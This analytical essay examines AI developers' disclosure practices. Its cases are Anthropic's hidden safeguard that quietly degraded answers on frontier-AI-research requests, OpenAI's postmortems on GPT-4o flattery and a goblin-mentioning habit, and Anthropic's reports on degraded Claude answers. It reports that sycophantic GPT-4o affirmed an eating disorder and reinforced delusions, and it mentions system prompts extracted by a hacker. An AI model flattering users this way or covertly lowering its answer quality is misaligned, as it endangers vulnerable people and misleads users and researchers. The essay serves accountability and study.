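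This was good disclosure in that anyone could read that the safeguard existed, what it targeted and roughly how often it would act, but no customer could find out whether it had acted on them. Understanding AI reports that critics objected that researchers could no longer trust their own measurements of the model. A researcher who got a poor answer about training software couldn't know whether Fable 5 was bad at the task or Anthropic had made it worse.

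Anthropic backed down the day after the launch, announcing that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, Anthropic said, which had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic called this choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives after the change.

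On 11 June Anthropic rewrote the passage and recorded the edit in a changelog at the front of its *System Card* (2026). This is better than OpenAI's unmarked edits to its release notes. But the changelog entry leaves out the fact that the first version was invisible, so a reader who wants the original wording needs a copy such as Willison's.

### Secrecy and what it protects

Developers have a reason to withhold some details. Sharma and colleagues left out parts of their method "to preserve system security", and someone who knew a filter's exact threshold, training examples and weak spots could get past it more easily. Each visible block also gives an attacker a little information. For biological weapons, the harm from one successful bypass could outweigh the annoyance of a great many students whose questions are blocked.

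The argument is much weaker for concealing that a filter exists. Users discovered both the name filter and OpenAI's router through normal use of ChatGPT, so silence about them gave little protection. It also left people guessing, and a conspiracy theory about David Mayer spread while they waited for an explanation. Sharma and colleagues published the full constitutions behind their classifiers, so Anthropic evidently thought it was safe to disclose the general rules, at least for a research system.

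Anthropic also has defenses other than secrecy. It now charges API customers for some refusals that arrive before any output, specifically to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It also keeps the traffic of its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Honest customers may be charged for a mistaken block and lose some privacy, but these measures let Anthropic tell people when a filter has acted.

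Anthropic's best argument for the invisible safeguard was that a visible one would have to be broader and would block more innocent people. Its billing rules suggest that this problem was at least partly temporary. Anthropic charges for early refusals only in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", and by September 2026, three months after the safeguard became visible, these included frontier model development. However, Anthropic gives no rate, so the low volume could simply reflect how few people ask about the subject.

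The table separates facts that developers could publish at little risk from facts that would help an attacker. The middle column is a judgement, and the last column covers the cases above.

| Fact | Help to someone evading the filter | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Very little, since users meet the filter anyway | Anthropic; OpenAI, but only after users had found the name filter |
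| Broad topics and products covered | Little | Anthropic, model by model; OpenAI and xAI in looser terms |
| Date of a change | Very little | Anthropic for its biology update; OpenAI gave advance notice of its router without an exact start date |
| Notice to the user when it acts | Some, because it confirms a block | Anthropic in its apps and API; OpenAI under some routed replies |
| Share of traffic affected | Very little | Anthropic |
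| Share of blocks that are mistakes | Very little as an overall figure | Nobody; Anthropic says only which categories have few |
| Share of harmful requests missed | Little overall, more if broken down by topic | Anthropic, for test attacks only |
| Threshold, training examples and known gaps | A great deal | Nobody in full |

The most useful figure still missing is the share of requests that are blocked by mistake, out of all those blocked. A developer could estimate it with little work by having reviewers read a random sample of blocked requests and count the harmless ones. With a sample of 400, the estimate would be within about five percentage points of the true share, at 95% confidence. Anthropic must already measure something like this to decide which refusals to charge for.

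## OpenAI's postmortems on flattery and on goblins

OpenAI has published postmortems on two faults that it traced to training. The first was flattery by GPT-4o after an update in April 2025, and the second was a habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI first noticed that November. In both cases, outsiders found a prompt edit before OpenAI had fully explained the cause, and some drew the wrong conclusion from the edit.

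### Nine days in 2025

OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Altman announced that it had improved "both intelligence and personality" but gave few details, according to BGR's *The ChatGPT Personality Update That Drove Everyone Crazy Was Finally Fixed*. Users complained right away. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!* in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter.

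By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update, and Altman promised fixes that day and during the coming week. Late that night the company edited ChatGPT's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring an earlier set of weights, over about 24 hours to keep ChatGPT stable. Free users got the old model before paying users. Someone who found ChatGPT less flattering on Monday morning was therefore probably still using the flattering model with an edited system prompt.

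OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had gone back to an earlier version. Willison (2025) called the post "relatively thin". On 2 May, OpenAI published a much longer post that gave the timing of each step and described the training.

### What went wrong in training

OpenAI tests many small changes to the training process separately and then merges them into each GPT-4o update. The April changes included better use of user feedback, memory and newer data, as well as a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a correct one, so a signal like this can reward flattery. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

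An invented example shows why testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the main signal scores a blunt, accurate answer 0.10 higher than a flattering one, and three changes each cut that lead by 0.04. Any one change leaves the blunt answer ahead by 0.06, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.02, and training starts to favor it.

OpenAI also tested the merged model, and its process failed at this step. None of the tests it ran before launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new model to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. But OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which are much the same measures that the new reward had trained the model to improve. A good result was therefore to be expected, and couldn't show that pleasing people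 was harmless.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it anyway because its metrics looked good. Willison (2025) thought this was the biggest mistake, and OpenAI agreed that it had been the wrong decision. Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that the company "hadn't run the right tests". OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would hold back a launch over problems of behavior or personality, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised fuller notices of later updates.

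The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI published little evidence for it. It called its findings an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have" played a part. It did not report how much weight the thumbs signal had or how a model trained without it compared. Training such a model would have been expensive, but it would have shown whether the signal was the main cause or one of several.

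The two posts also leave some doubt about how new the use of thumbs data was. On 29 April OpenAI described thumbs feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models, but on 2 May it said this update had introduced "an additional reward signal" based on it. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have used the data this way after collecting it for a couple of years. Perhaps OpenAI had used it before in some weaker form.

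### From the prompt to the weights

After the Sunday night edit, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin gave the first explanation from inside the company, which was different. He wrote that OpenAI had launched the update with "a system message that had unintended behavior effects" and had now found an antidote. A system message is a system prompt, so he was attributing both the fault and the fix to the prompt.

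OpenAI doesn't publish that prompt, but a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had extracted copies from before and after the edit, and Willison (2025) made a diff of them. In the old version, OpenAI told ChatGPT to adapt to the user's tone and "Try to match the user’s vibe". In the new one, it told ChatGPT to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Two days later, in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, Goldman (2025) published both texts in Fortune and reported that the differences could have caused the flattery, though she thought the problem probably had deeper causes than a few words.

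Willison later added a correction. OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe was not the cause, and others had reported that it had been in the prompt for much longer. The new text was only a temporary workaround during the rollback.

An instruction already in place before 24 April can't by itself explain why ChatGPT changed that week. It could still have made things worse, because a model newly trained to please people might take "match the user's vibe" further than the previous version did. OpenAI doesn't discuss the launch prompt in either post, so readers can't tell whether it tested McLaughlin's explanation and rejected it or simply stopped using it.

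By Tuesday, OpenAI's explanation had shifted to training, and it blamed short-term feedback. Its post that day listed better system prompts among its future plans but didn't mention the system prompt edit it had made two days earlier. On Thursday, Goldman was still reporting the prompt as a possible cause. OpenAI didn't describe the edit until Friday, when it called it a way to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly" but didn't say how much of the impact it had mitigated.

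The rollback is the best public evidence that training caused the flattery. If the launch prompt had caused it, the Sunday edit should have fixed it, and OpenAI would have had little reason to withdraw an update it had spent weeks preparing.

Outsiders could have checked at the time whether ChatGPT's system prompt was causing the flattery. The Decoder noted that an API model called chatgpt-4o-latest pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. A programmer who got the same flattery from it that weekend, without the system prompt, would have had good evidence that the prompt wasn't the cause. Two extracted prompts, even if accurate, could show only what OpenAI had edited. Readers of xAI's repository made a similar mistake that July, when they blamed Grok's outburst on the prompt lines they could see.

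Adler also warned Goldman that a quick fix, such as telling a model not to flatter people, may instead teach it "don’t be sycophantic when it’ll be obvious". The model would stop giving gushing compliments but keep agreeing with bad plans in a more sober tone, which would be harder to notice and probably more harmful.

### What OpenAI's employees told the New York Times

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It supports OpenAI's account of the cause, reporting that the teams who examined the update found they had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. It doesn't mention the Sunday prompt edit.

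They do add a motive. Four employees said that people in the A/B test of the April update, which OpenAI's staff called HH, had preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. By then the return rate had become an important measure inside the company. In its long post, OpenAI did not disclose that daily return rates counted in HH's favor. It wrote only that the test users seemed to like the model, and listed "usage patterns" among the things such tests look at.

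The investigation also seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn’t explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep a conversation going and to praise the user. According to three employees, that team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if nobody wrote the word in a formal test report, and OpenAI admitted that it had discussed the risk "for a while". But readers of the postmortem would have thought the testers felt only a vague unease, when by the Times's account they had identified the problem and had a name for it.

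OpenAI's posts described the model it put back as an earlier version with "more balanced" behavior, without giving a name or a date. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as an update from late March, known internally as GG, and report that GG was sycophantic too. Altman had hinted at this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI could have gone back further, but GG was better at math, science and coding than its predecessor, and the company didn't want to lose those gains.

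Other evidence supports this. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, traced the first serious warnings to an X account called Near, about ten days before the complaints peaked. At that point, HH had not reached anyone outside the A/B test. Altman and other executives had started getting strange emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

DeepLearning.AI's newsletter reported instead that OpenAI had gone back to gpt-4o-2024-11-20, a snapshot from the previous November. The Times is more likely to be right, since it had sources inside the company and its account fits Altman's remark. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), when OpenAI released the March update, it offered the model to API customers only as chatgpt-4o-latest and said a dated version would come later. If the newsletter was wrong, it may have looked for the last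 dated snapshot before April and found November's.

This matters because hundreds of millions of people used the restored model. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine were hospitalized and three died. The article doesn't tie each case to a version, and some of the conversations began before HH, so we can't tell from these cases how much harm GG did. They are still a good reason to ask whether GG was safe. Calling it "more balanced" doesn't establish that, because any model less flattering than HH would fit the description.

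The pressure behind the launch also remained. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5, Turley told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Tests after the rollback

Outside tests give only partial evidence about the restored version. After the rollback, a CNN reporter asked ChatGPT whether she was a god (CNN, 2025). It first offered to explore the question as a metaphor, then said that no evidence supported the idea that any human is a deity. That is a reasonable answer, but it is a single reply, and HH might have given the same one.

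Researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford tested models with Elephant, a benchmark for sycophancy, and found some sycophancy in every one, VentureBeat reported. GPT-4o had some of the highest levels of social sycophancy, according to a summary of that report, *After GPT-4o backlash, researchers benchmark models on moral endorsement*. But OpenAI used the name GPT-4o for several sets of weights, so a high score for "GPT-4o" doesn't establish how GG behaved in the app.

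*Syco-bench* is better suited to a case in which the developer changed both the prompt and the weights, because it scores models with and without the system prompt from the developer's website. It has four parts:

- whether the model sides with the user against a friend in an argument
- whether its position shifts with the user's
- whether it prefers an idea because the user had it
- whether it plays along with delusions

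Scores on the four parts are only weakly related, so a developer could stop a model from praising people's ideas without making it any less likely to accept their delusions.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and less likely to reinforce delusions. This fits the Times's account, in which GPT-4o still had the problem. But judging the rollback requires comparing HH with GG on the same questions and with the same prompt. OpenAI had both models but gave no such comparison in either post. Outsiders had access to HH for only a few days, and they probably can't test GG now either, because OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and removed chatgpt-4o-latest from the API on 17 February.

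### How goblins got into the training

The goblin postmortem, published on 29 April 2026, covers a much less serious fault but contains better evidence. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI didn't give the starting rates. It took no action then because the numbers didn't look alarming.

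GPT-5.4 mentioned creatures even more often, and this time OpenAI checked which users were seeing them. One of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the rate of mentions per response was about 78 times as high with Nerdy as without it: (66.7 ÷ 2.5) ÷ (33.3 ÷ 97.5) ≈ 78.

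The goblins turned up less evenly than expected if the models had just picked up a fashionable word from the internet. The playful prompt could explain some of the difference, but not the increase from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training. It used Codex to compare responses the model had written during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the creature responses higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

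OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it audited. The smallest number that gives 76.2% is 21, with the reward favoring creatures in 16. If the reward were equally likely to favor creatures or not, and the datasets were independent, 16 or more out of 21 would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time. A larger audit with the same percentage would make chance an even less likely explanation. But OpenAI picked out this signal because it "stood out", and the more signals a company checks, the more likely it is that one stands out by chance. The percentage also shows only how often the reward favored creatures, not how strongly.

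This still didn't explain the goblins in ordinary conversations, because OpenAI had used the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. So OpenAI measured how often the model mentioned creatures as training progressed, with and without that prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions tripled from 3% to 9% of responses with the prompt, they might have risen from 0.04% to 0.12% of responses without it.

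OpenAI thinks a feedback loop helped the habit spread. The reward favored a playful style, and some of the playful responses mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI then used some of the model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the model learned the word from those as well. The company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. It also found mentions of frogs, but most of those were legitimate.

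Outsiders can't check these figures, which come from private conversations and training records. But the argument is much easier to judge than the one about flattery, because OpenAI named a single reward, showed which responses that reward favored and tested whether the effect spread. If OpenAI had done the same for the thumbs signal in 2025, readers would know far more about the flattery, which did real harm.

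### Four repairs

OpenAI made four changes to get rid of the goblins, and they didn't all work on the same models.

| Repair | Layer | Where it could help | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | Product settings, with the prompt behind them | ChatGPT users who had chosen Nerdy | Goblins in everyone else's responses |
| Removed the reward that favored creature words | Weights | Models trained afterwards | GPT-5.5 and older models |
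| Filtered training data that contained creature words | Weights | Models trained afterwards | GPT-5.5 and older models |
| Added a line to Codex's developer prompt | Prompt | GPT-5.5 in Codex | GPT-5.5 everywhere else |

The third repair isn't a filter on replies. OpenAI screened the examples the model learns from, so the effect is in the weights.

Retiring the Nerdy personality should have cut mentions of goblins by about two-thirds, if its former users then saw them at the same rate as everyone else. OpenAI's chart of ChatGPT traffic shows a drop for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which the company attributes to the retirement. Mentions rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality. This is the clearest sign in the postmortem that the habit was in the weights, since a Nerdy prompt could not have caused the rise.

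The two training fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and OpenAI added the prompt line. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat personality problems as reasons to delay a launch. It evidently didn't think the goblins justified a delay, which seems reasonable for a fault it called harmless in small doses.

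### The line in Codex

Codex's code is open source, so anyone could read the line before OpenAI explained it. On 28 April, the day before the postmortem, Willison (2026) quoted it from the instructions for GPT-5.5: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The only exception was for creatures clearly relevant to the user's question.

Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* correctly described the source as a document OpenAI had posted on GitHub. Others made it sound like a secret. *OpenAI Chases Goblins, Gremlins From Answers* (2026) had "Leak reveals quirky ban" under its headline, although the article said the text came from documentation on GitHub. The source affects how far a reader can trust the wording. Pliny's copies of the ChatGPT prompt came out of the model, which might have garbled them, whereas the Codex line came from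 OpenAI's own file.

Outsiders got the history wrong even though the text was authentic. A report carried by Slashdot said that the same file's instructions for earlier models had no rule about goblins, and inferred from this that OpenAI was "fighting a new problem" in its latest release. OpenAI's postmortem later dated the habit to GPT-5.1, about five months before that release. The file showed when OpenAI started to suppress the goblins in Codex, but the older models had the habit too, and OpenAI had dealt with it elsewhere or put up with it.

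OpenAI published a command for restoring the goblins, which makes the goblin rule unusually easy to test. The command copies GPT-5.5's instructions from the user's computer, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. A tester can give Codex the same tasks with and without the rule and count the creatures it mentions. The command also deletes anything else on those lines, so the tester would need to check what it removed before attributing a difference to the goblin rule alone.

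It is still unclear whether later models need the goblin instruction. On 16 May 2026, brianpeiris linked to the prompt on GitHub in a forum post, *Ladies and gentleman, we have reached peak Agentic AI Coding*, and noted that the instruction appeared twice. GPT-5.5 was still OpenAI's latest model then, so we can't tell from the post whether the retraining worked. OpenAI gave no date for removing the reward and no figures for a model trained without it.

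GPT-5.6, released that July, and GPT-6 are the models to check for whether the retraining worked. If OpenAI's Codex instructions for them still forbid mentioning goblins, the company either doubts its retraining or has left the line in as a precaution. If the line is gone, someone would still have to count how often the models mention goblins, because a removed instruction may turn out to be needed again, as when "genuinely" returned to Claude's banned words. If a model mentions a creature once in 1,000 responses on average, a tester needs about 3,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing even one mention.

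## Anthropic's postmortems on degraded answers

OpenAI traced both of its faults to training. Anthropic published two postmortems, in September 2025 and April 2026, on a case that is harder for outsiders. Claude's answers got worse while its weights, by Anthropic's account, stayed the same. The company describes six faults, three in the software that serves the model and three in Claude Code. Only one of the six was a line in a prompt.

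### Three serving faults in August 2025

The first fault began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic was preparing to offer Claude Sonnet 4 with a million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and had set up separate servers for it. An error sent some short requests to those servers, and users got worse answers. Anthropic calls this a routing error, but unlike OpenAI's safety router, it apparently kept users on the same model, Sonnet 4. The company doesn't explain why the long-context servers handled short requests badly.

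At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August Anthropic changed how it spread traffic across its servers, which unintentionally misrouted many more short requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. The peak was much lower on other companies' clouds, at 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

Even so, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Programmers send a lot of requests, so a small error rate can affect that many people. If each request has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 50 has a 33% chance of having at least one misrouted (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ ≈ 0.33). The errors also came in clusters, because follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so one programmer could get repeated bad answers while a colleague noticed nothing. Anthropic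 corrected the routing code on 4 September and finished rolling out the fix on its own platform by 16 September.

The second fault put the stray Thai and Chinese characters into English replies and obvious syntax errors into code. On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, and an optimization meant to speed them up sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The fault lasted three days in Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, and until 2 September in Sonnet 4, when Anthropic rolled the change back. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters before it deploys new serving code. It didn't say how many requests the fault had affected.

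The third fault has a longer history. Before Claude's software draws a token at random, it finds the most probable ones by sorting numbers across the dozens of chips that run the model. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this on its TPUs. In December 2024, the company noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the list and added a workaround.

In August 2025 Anthropic found the cause. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler (the program that translates code into instructions for the chip) converted some steps to 32 bits. Near 0.4, the values a 16-bit number can hold are about 0.002 apart, so 0.4004 and 0.4010 are stored as the same number, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Two steps of the calculation could therefore pick different tokens as the most probable.

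Anthropic rewrote the code to fix this and removed the workaround on 25 or 26 August (its postmortem gives both dates). The workaround had been hiding a worse fault in the approximate method, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. In the earlier example, Claude could lose "water" from its list and have to finish "take the tablet with" using a less likely word. The fault depended on how many requests the chips were handling together and whether engineers had debugging tools on, so the same prompt could work one time and fail the next.

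Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code for that model on 4 September. It rolled back the code for Opus 3 on 12 September, after user reports that fitted the pattern. It couldn't reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but rolled that back too. It then switched to an exact method, which uses slightly more computing, and warned customers that this might change which unlikely tokens stay on the list. A repair to serving software can therefore slightly change a model's answers.

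### Why users suspected a different model

Users got worse answers under the same model name, and Anthropic had announced no change. The faults overlapped, and each affected different models at different rates. By late August, developers were sharing examples of weak answers on Reddit, X and YouTube, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. A secretly replaced or cut-down model would have explained most of what they saw.

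Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not at first connect them with that day's traffic change, which looked routine.

Such complaints also had a poor reputation. The Decoder recalls that users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber" in 2023, and that similar complaints came up in August 2024. Willison notes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that they are often unfounded. This time users were right that Claude had got worse, but new weights were not the cause. Two of the three faults never occurred on Amazon's cloud, and the third was rare there. A customer who also used Claude through Amazon could therefore compare the same model on two platforms,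 and a difference between them would point to the serving software.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The first of the 2026 faults began on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It made the change because Claude sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program seemed to have frozen. In testing, medium effort had given "slightly lower intelligence" and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew that answers would get somewhat worse, but it misjudged how much users would mind. It reversed the change on 7 April.

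Anthropic's postmortem dates the reversal to 7 April for all customers, without distinguishing between them. The 7 April entry in its *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code, lists API, cloud, Team and Enterprise users but not individual subscribers on the Pro and Max plans. Those subscribers may have got the higher default in another way or on another day.

The second fault caused Claude to lose the record of why it was doing things. Claude Code normally sends the whole conversation with each request, including Claude's earlier reasoning. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires if the user is away for long enough. On 26 March the company made a change intended to make resuming an old session cheaper and faster. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the earlier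 reasoning once. Because of a bug, it went on deleting reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose Claude decides in the morning not to rename a file because another program depends on it. After a lunch break in the session, Claude can still see its edits but not its reason for leaving the file alone, so it might rename it. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also led to complaints that usage limits ran out too fast, because a conversation with missing text no longer matches the cache.

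The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the program. Two unrelated experiments hid it from engineers trying to reproduce it, who took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. Opus 4.7 later found the bug when the company gave it the faulty code and enough of the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

The third fault was the prompt line that set word limits for Claude Code's replies, which was in place from 16 to 20 April. Anthropic had tested the line for several weeks without finding a problem. It linked the line to the 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 only when it ran a broader set of evaluations after the complaints.

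This is fairly weak evidence for what Anthropic calls an "outsized effect on intelligence". Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many it ran. If it ran 20, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Two models showed the same drop, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Still, Anthropic didn't need strong proof before deleting the line, because deleting a line has almost no downside.

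### The six faults by layer

| Fault | Dates | Layer | Reported reach | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | From 5 August 2025; fix began 4 September | Serving software | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Corrected routing code |
| Stray characters and syntax errors | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Serving software | No figure | Rollback |
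| Likely tokens lost | 25 or 26 August to 4 September 2025 (12 September for Opus 3) | Serving software | No figure | Rollback, then an exact method |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Product settings | Claude Code users who kept the default | Default restored |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Claude Code's own software | Sessions resumed after an hour or more | Corrected code |
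| Word limits | 16 to 20 April 2026 | Prompt | No figure | Line deleted |

Anthropic didn't retrain a model or change a filter to fix any of these faults. Someone who checked every model name and prompt in its archive would have found no trace of either episode, and might have concluded that the complaints were imaginary.

The deleted-reasoning fault is the hardest to classify. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) groups all three of the 2026 faults as changes to the "product layer". This one is closest to a serving fault because the error was in code that controls what text reaches the model, but that code is part of Claude Code, not the servers that run Claude.

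After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live servers. Tests of the API would not have caught the 2026 faults, which were all in Claude Code, and many employees were using a different build from the one customers had. In April Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public build, test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model, and roll out risky changes gradually, but it did not promise to publish the prompt.

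### How outsiders could read the prompt anyway

Anthropic's archive leaves out Claude Code, but the program runs on customers' computers and includes most of its prompt text. Piebald, a software company, extracts this text within minutes of each release for its public collection, *Claude Code System Prompts* (2026), whose changelog covered 216 versions by June 2026. A second tracker, described in marckrenn's *claude-code-changelog*, posts a summary of each change on X. An earlier comparison, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), found Anthropic moving from rigid rules toward looser guidelines.

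Extracted text does not always match what Claude Code sends, because the program assembles its prompt from more than 500 possible pieces according to the user's settings. Zechner (2025) captured the final text by adding a few lines of JavaScript to Claude Code that recorded every request and reply, including the system prompt and tool descriptions. On 16 April 2026, the day it shipped the word limits, Anthropic also announced in its changelog an official setting for logging complete requests and replies.

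So a determined user could have read the line on the day it took effect. Recognizing it as a cause of bad code would have been harder, since Anthropic had tested it for weeks and seen nothing wrong. It isn't clear that anyone outside the company connected the line with the complaints before the postmortem of 23 April.

Recorded requests could probably have exposed the other two faults as well. Claude Code sends the effort level to the API in each request, and the reasoning bug made it also send an instruction to keep only the latest block of reasoning. A user who compared requests from before and after a long break might have spotted that instruction. The 2025 faults left no trace on customers' computers because the requests were correct and the errors happened on Anthropic's servers.

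### What Anthropic told users in the meantime

In 2025 Anthropic published its full explanation about six weeks after users began complaining, but it released parts of it earlier. On 29 August it acknowledged that Opus 4.1 had given degraded answers for 56.5 hours because of a change to its serving software. On its status page on 9 September, Anthropic described two more bugs and said both were resolved. Three days later it added that one of them had also affected Opus 3.

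In its 9 September notice, Anthropic said the first bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be fair for the whole month, but the notice left out the 16% peak and the number of Claude Code users affected.

In 2026 the postmortem came 50 days after the first change. Rajesh Jethwa, chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, told LeadDev that it was "a constructive step" but pointed out the gap of roughly seven weeks. For most of that time, Anthropic's answer was that users could raise the effort setting themselves, as Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, wrote on X on 6 March. When reporters asked in mid-April about the complaints, the company referred them to the same post, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

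The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, who analyzed logs of her team's Claude Code sessions. She found that Claude was thinking less and had begun editing code before reading enough of it. She linked the decline to a change that hid Claude's reasoning from users, according to TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks*.

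Cherny replied on 6 April on the forum Hacker News, under the username bcherny, that the change affected only what the program displayed. Logs saved after the change would no longer contain the raw reasoning, so an analysis of them could mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. This is a good objection to her measurements of thinking, but it doesn't explain why Claude read less code before editing, because the logs would still have recorded what it read.

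Cherny also pointed to the lower effort setting, and said Claude Code had shown users a dialog about it. Some users replied that Claude rushed its work even on high effort. He asked them for bug reports to see whether there was a fault or the results were "within variance". The bug that deleted reasoning had by then been active for 11 days and could affect a session at any effort setting.

*Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that executives had also told critics that the changes were in the public changelog. The changelog gave little information about two of the three faults. Its entries for 26 March don't mention deleting old reasoning, though one describes a new message encouraging people to clear the conversation after a break of at least 75 minutes. The entries for 10 April don't mention the repair of that fault, and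 those for 16 April don't mention the word limits.

### Did Anthropic degrade Claude on purpose?

Anthropic has denied three times that it deliberately degrades its models. On 9 September 2025 it said it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". Willison (2025) read this as a response to accusations that Anthropic was trying to save money. Eight days later it said it never reduces quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load". In April 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models."

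The April statement is true if "models" means the weights. But Anthropic had chosen a default that it knew gave slightly worse results, to cut waiting times and make users' limits last longer. *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) objects that users experience results rather than intent. Most subscribers would care about the product they paid for, whichever layer had changed.

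Many critics suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it. Nolan reports that the company had suffered outages and tightened usage limits at peak hours. The revenue chief of OpenAI, a competitor, also claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing power. Dave Kennedy, chief executive of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. If that figure is right, the decline was serious, but the figure is not evidence of a motive.

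Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", and that the whole industry was short of computing power. But it said the Claude Code problems "had specific technical causes that we documented in full". It had already denied to Axios that the lower effort setting was related to a shortage.

The most specific accusation came from a commenter called noxa, who replied to bcherny and claimed to have written the AMD report. According to noxa, Anthropic had made the amount of thinking subscribers got depend on server load, then hidden the reasoning so that nobody would notice. Noxa estimated that Claude was doing about a tenth as much thinking as before, even with effort set to the maximum. The lower default can't explain that, but the reasoning bug might explain some of the bad work noxa saw.

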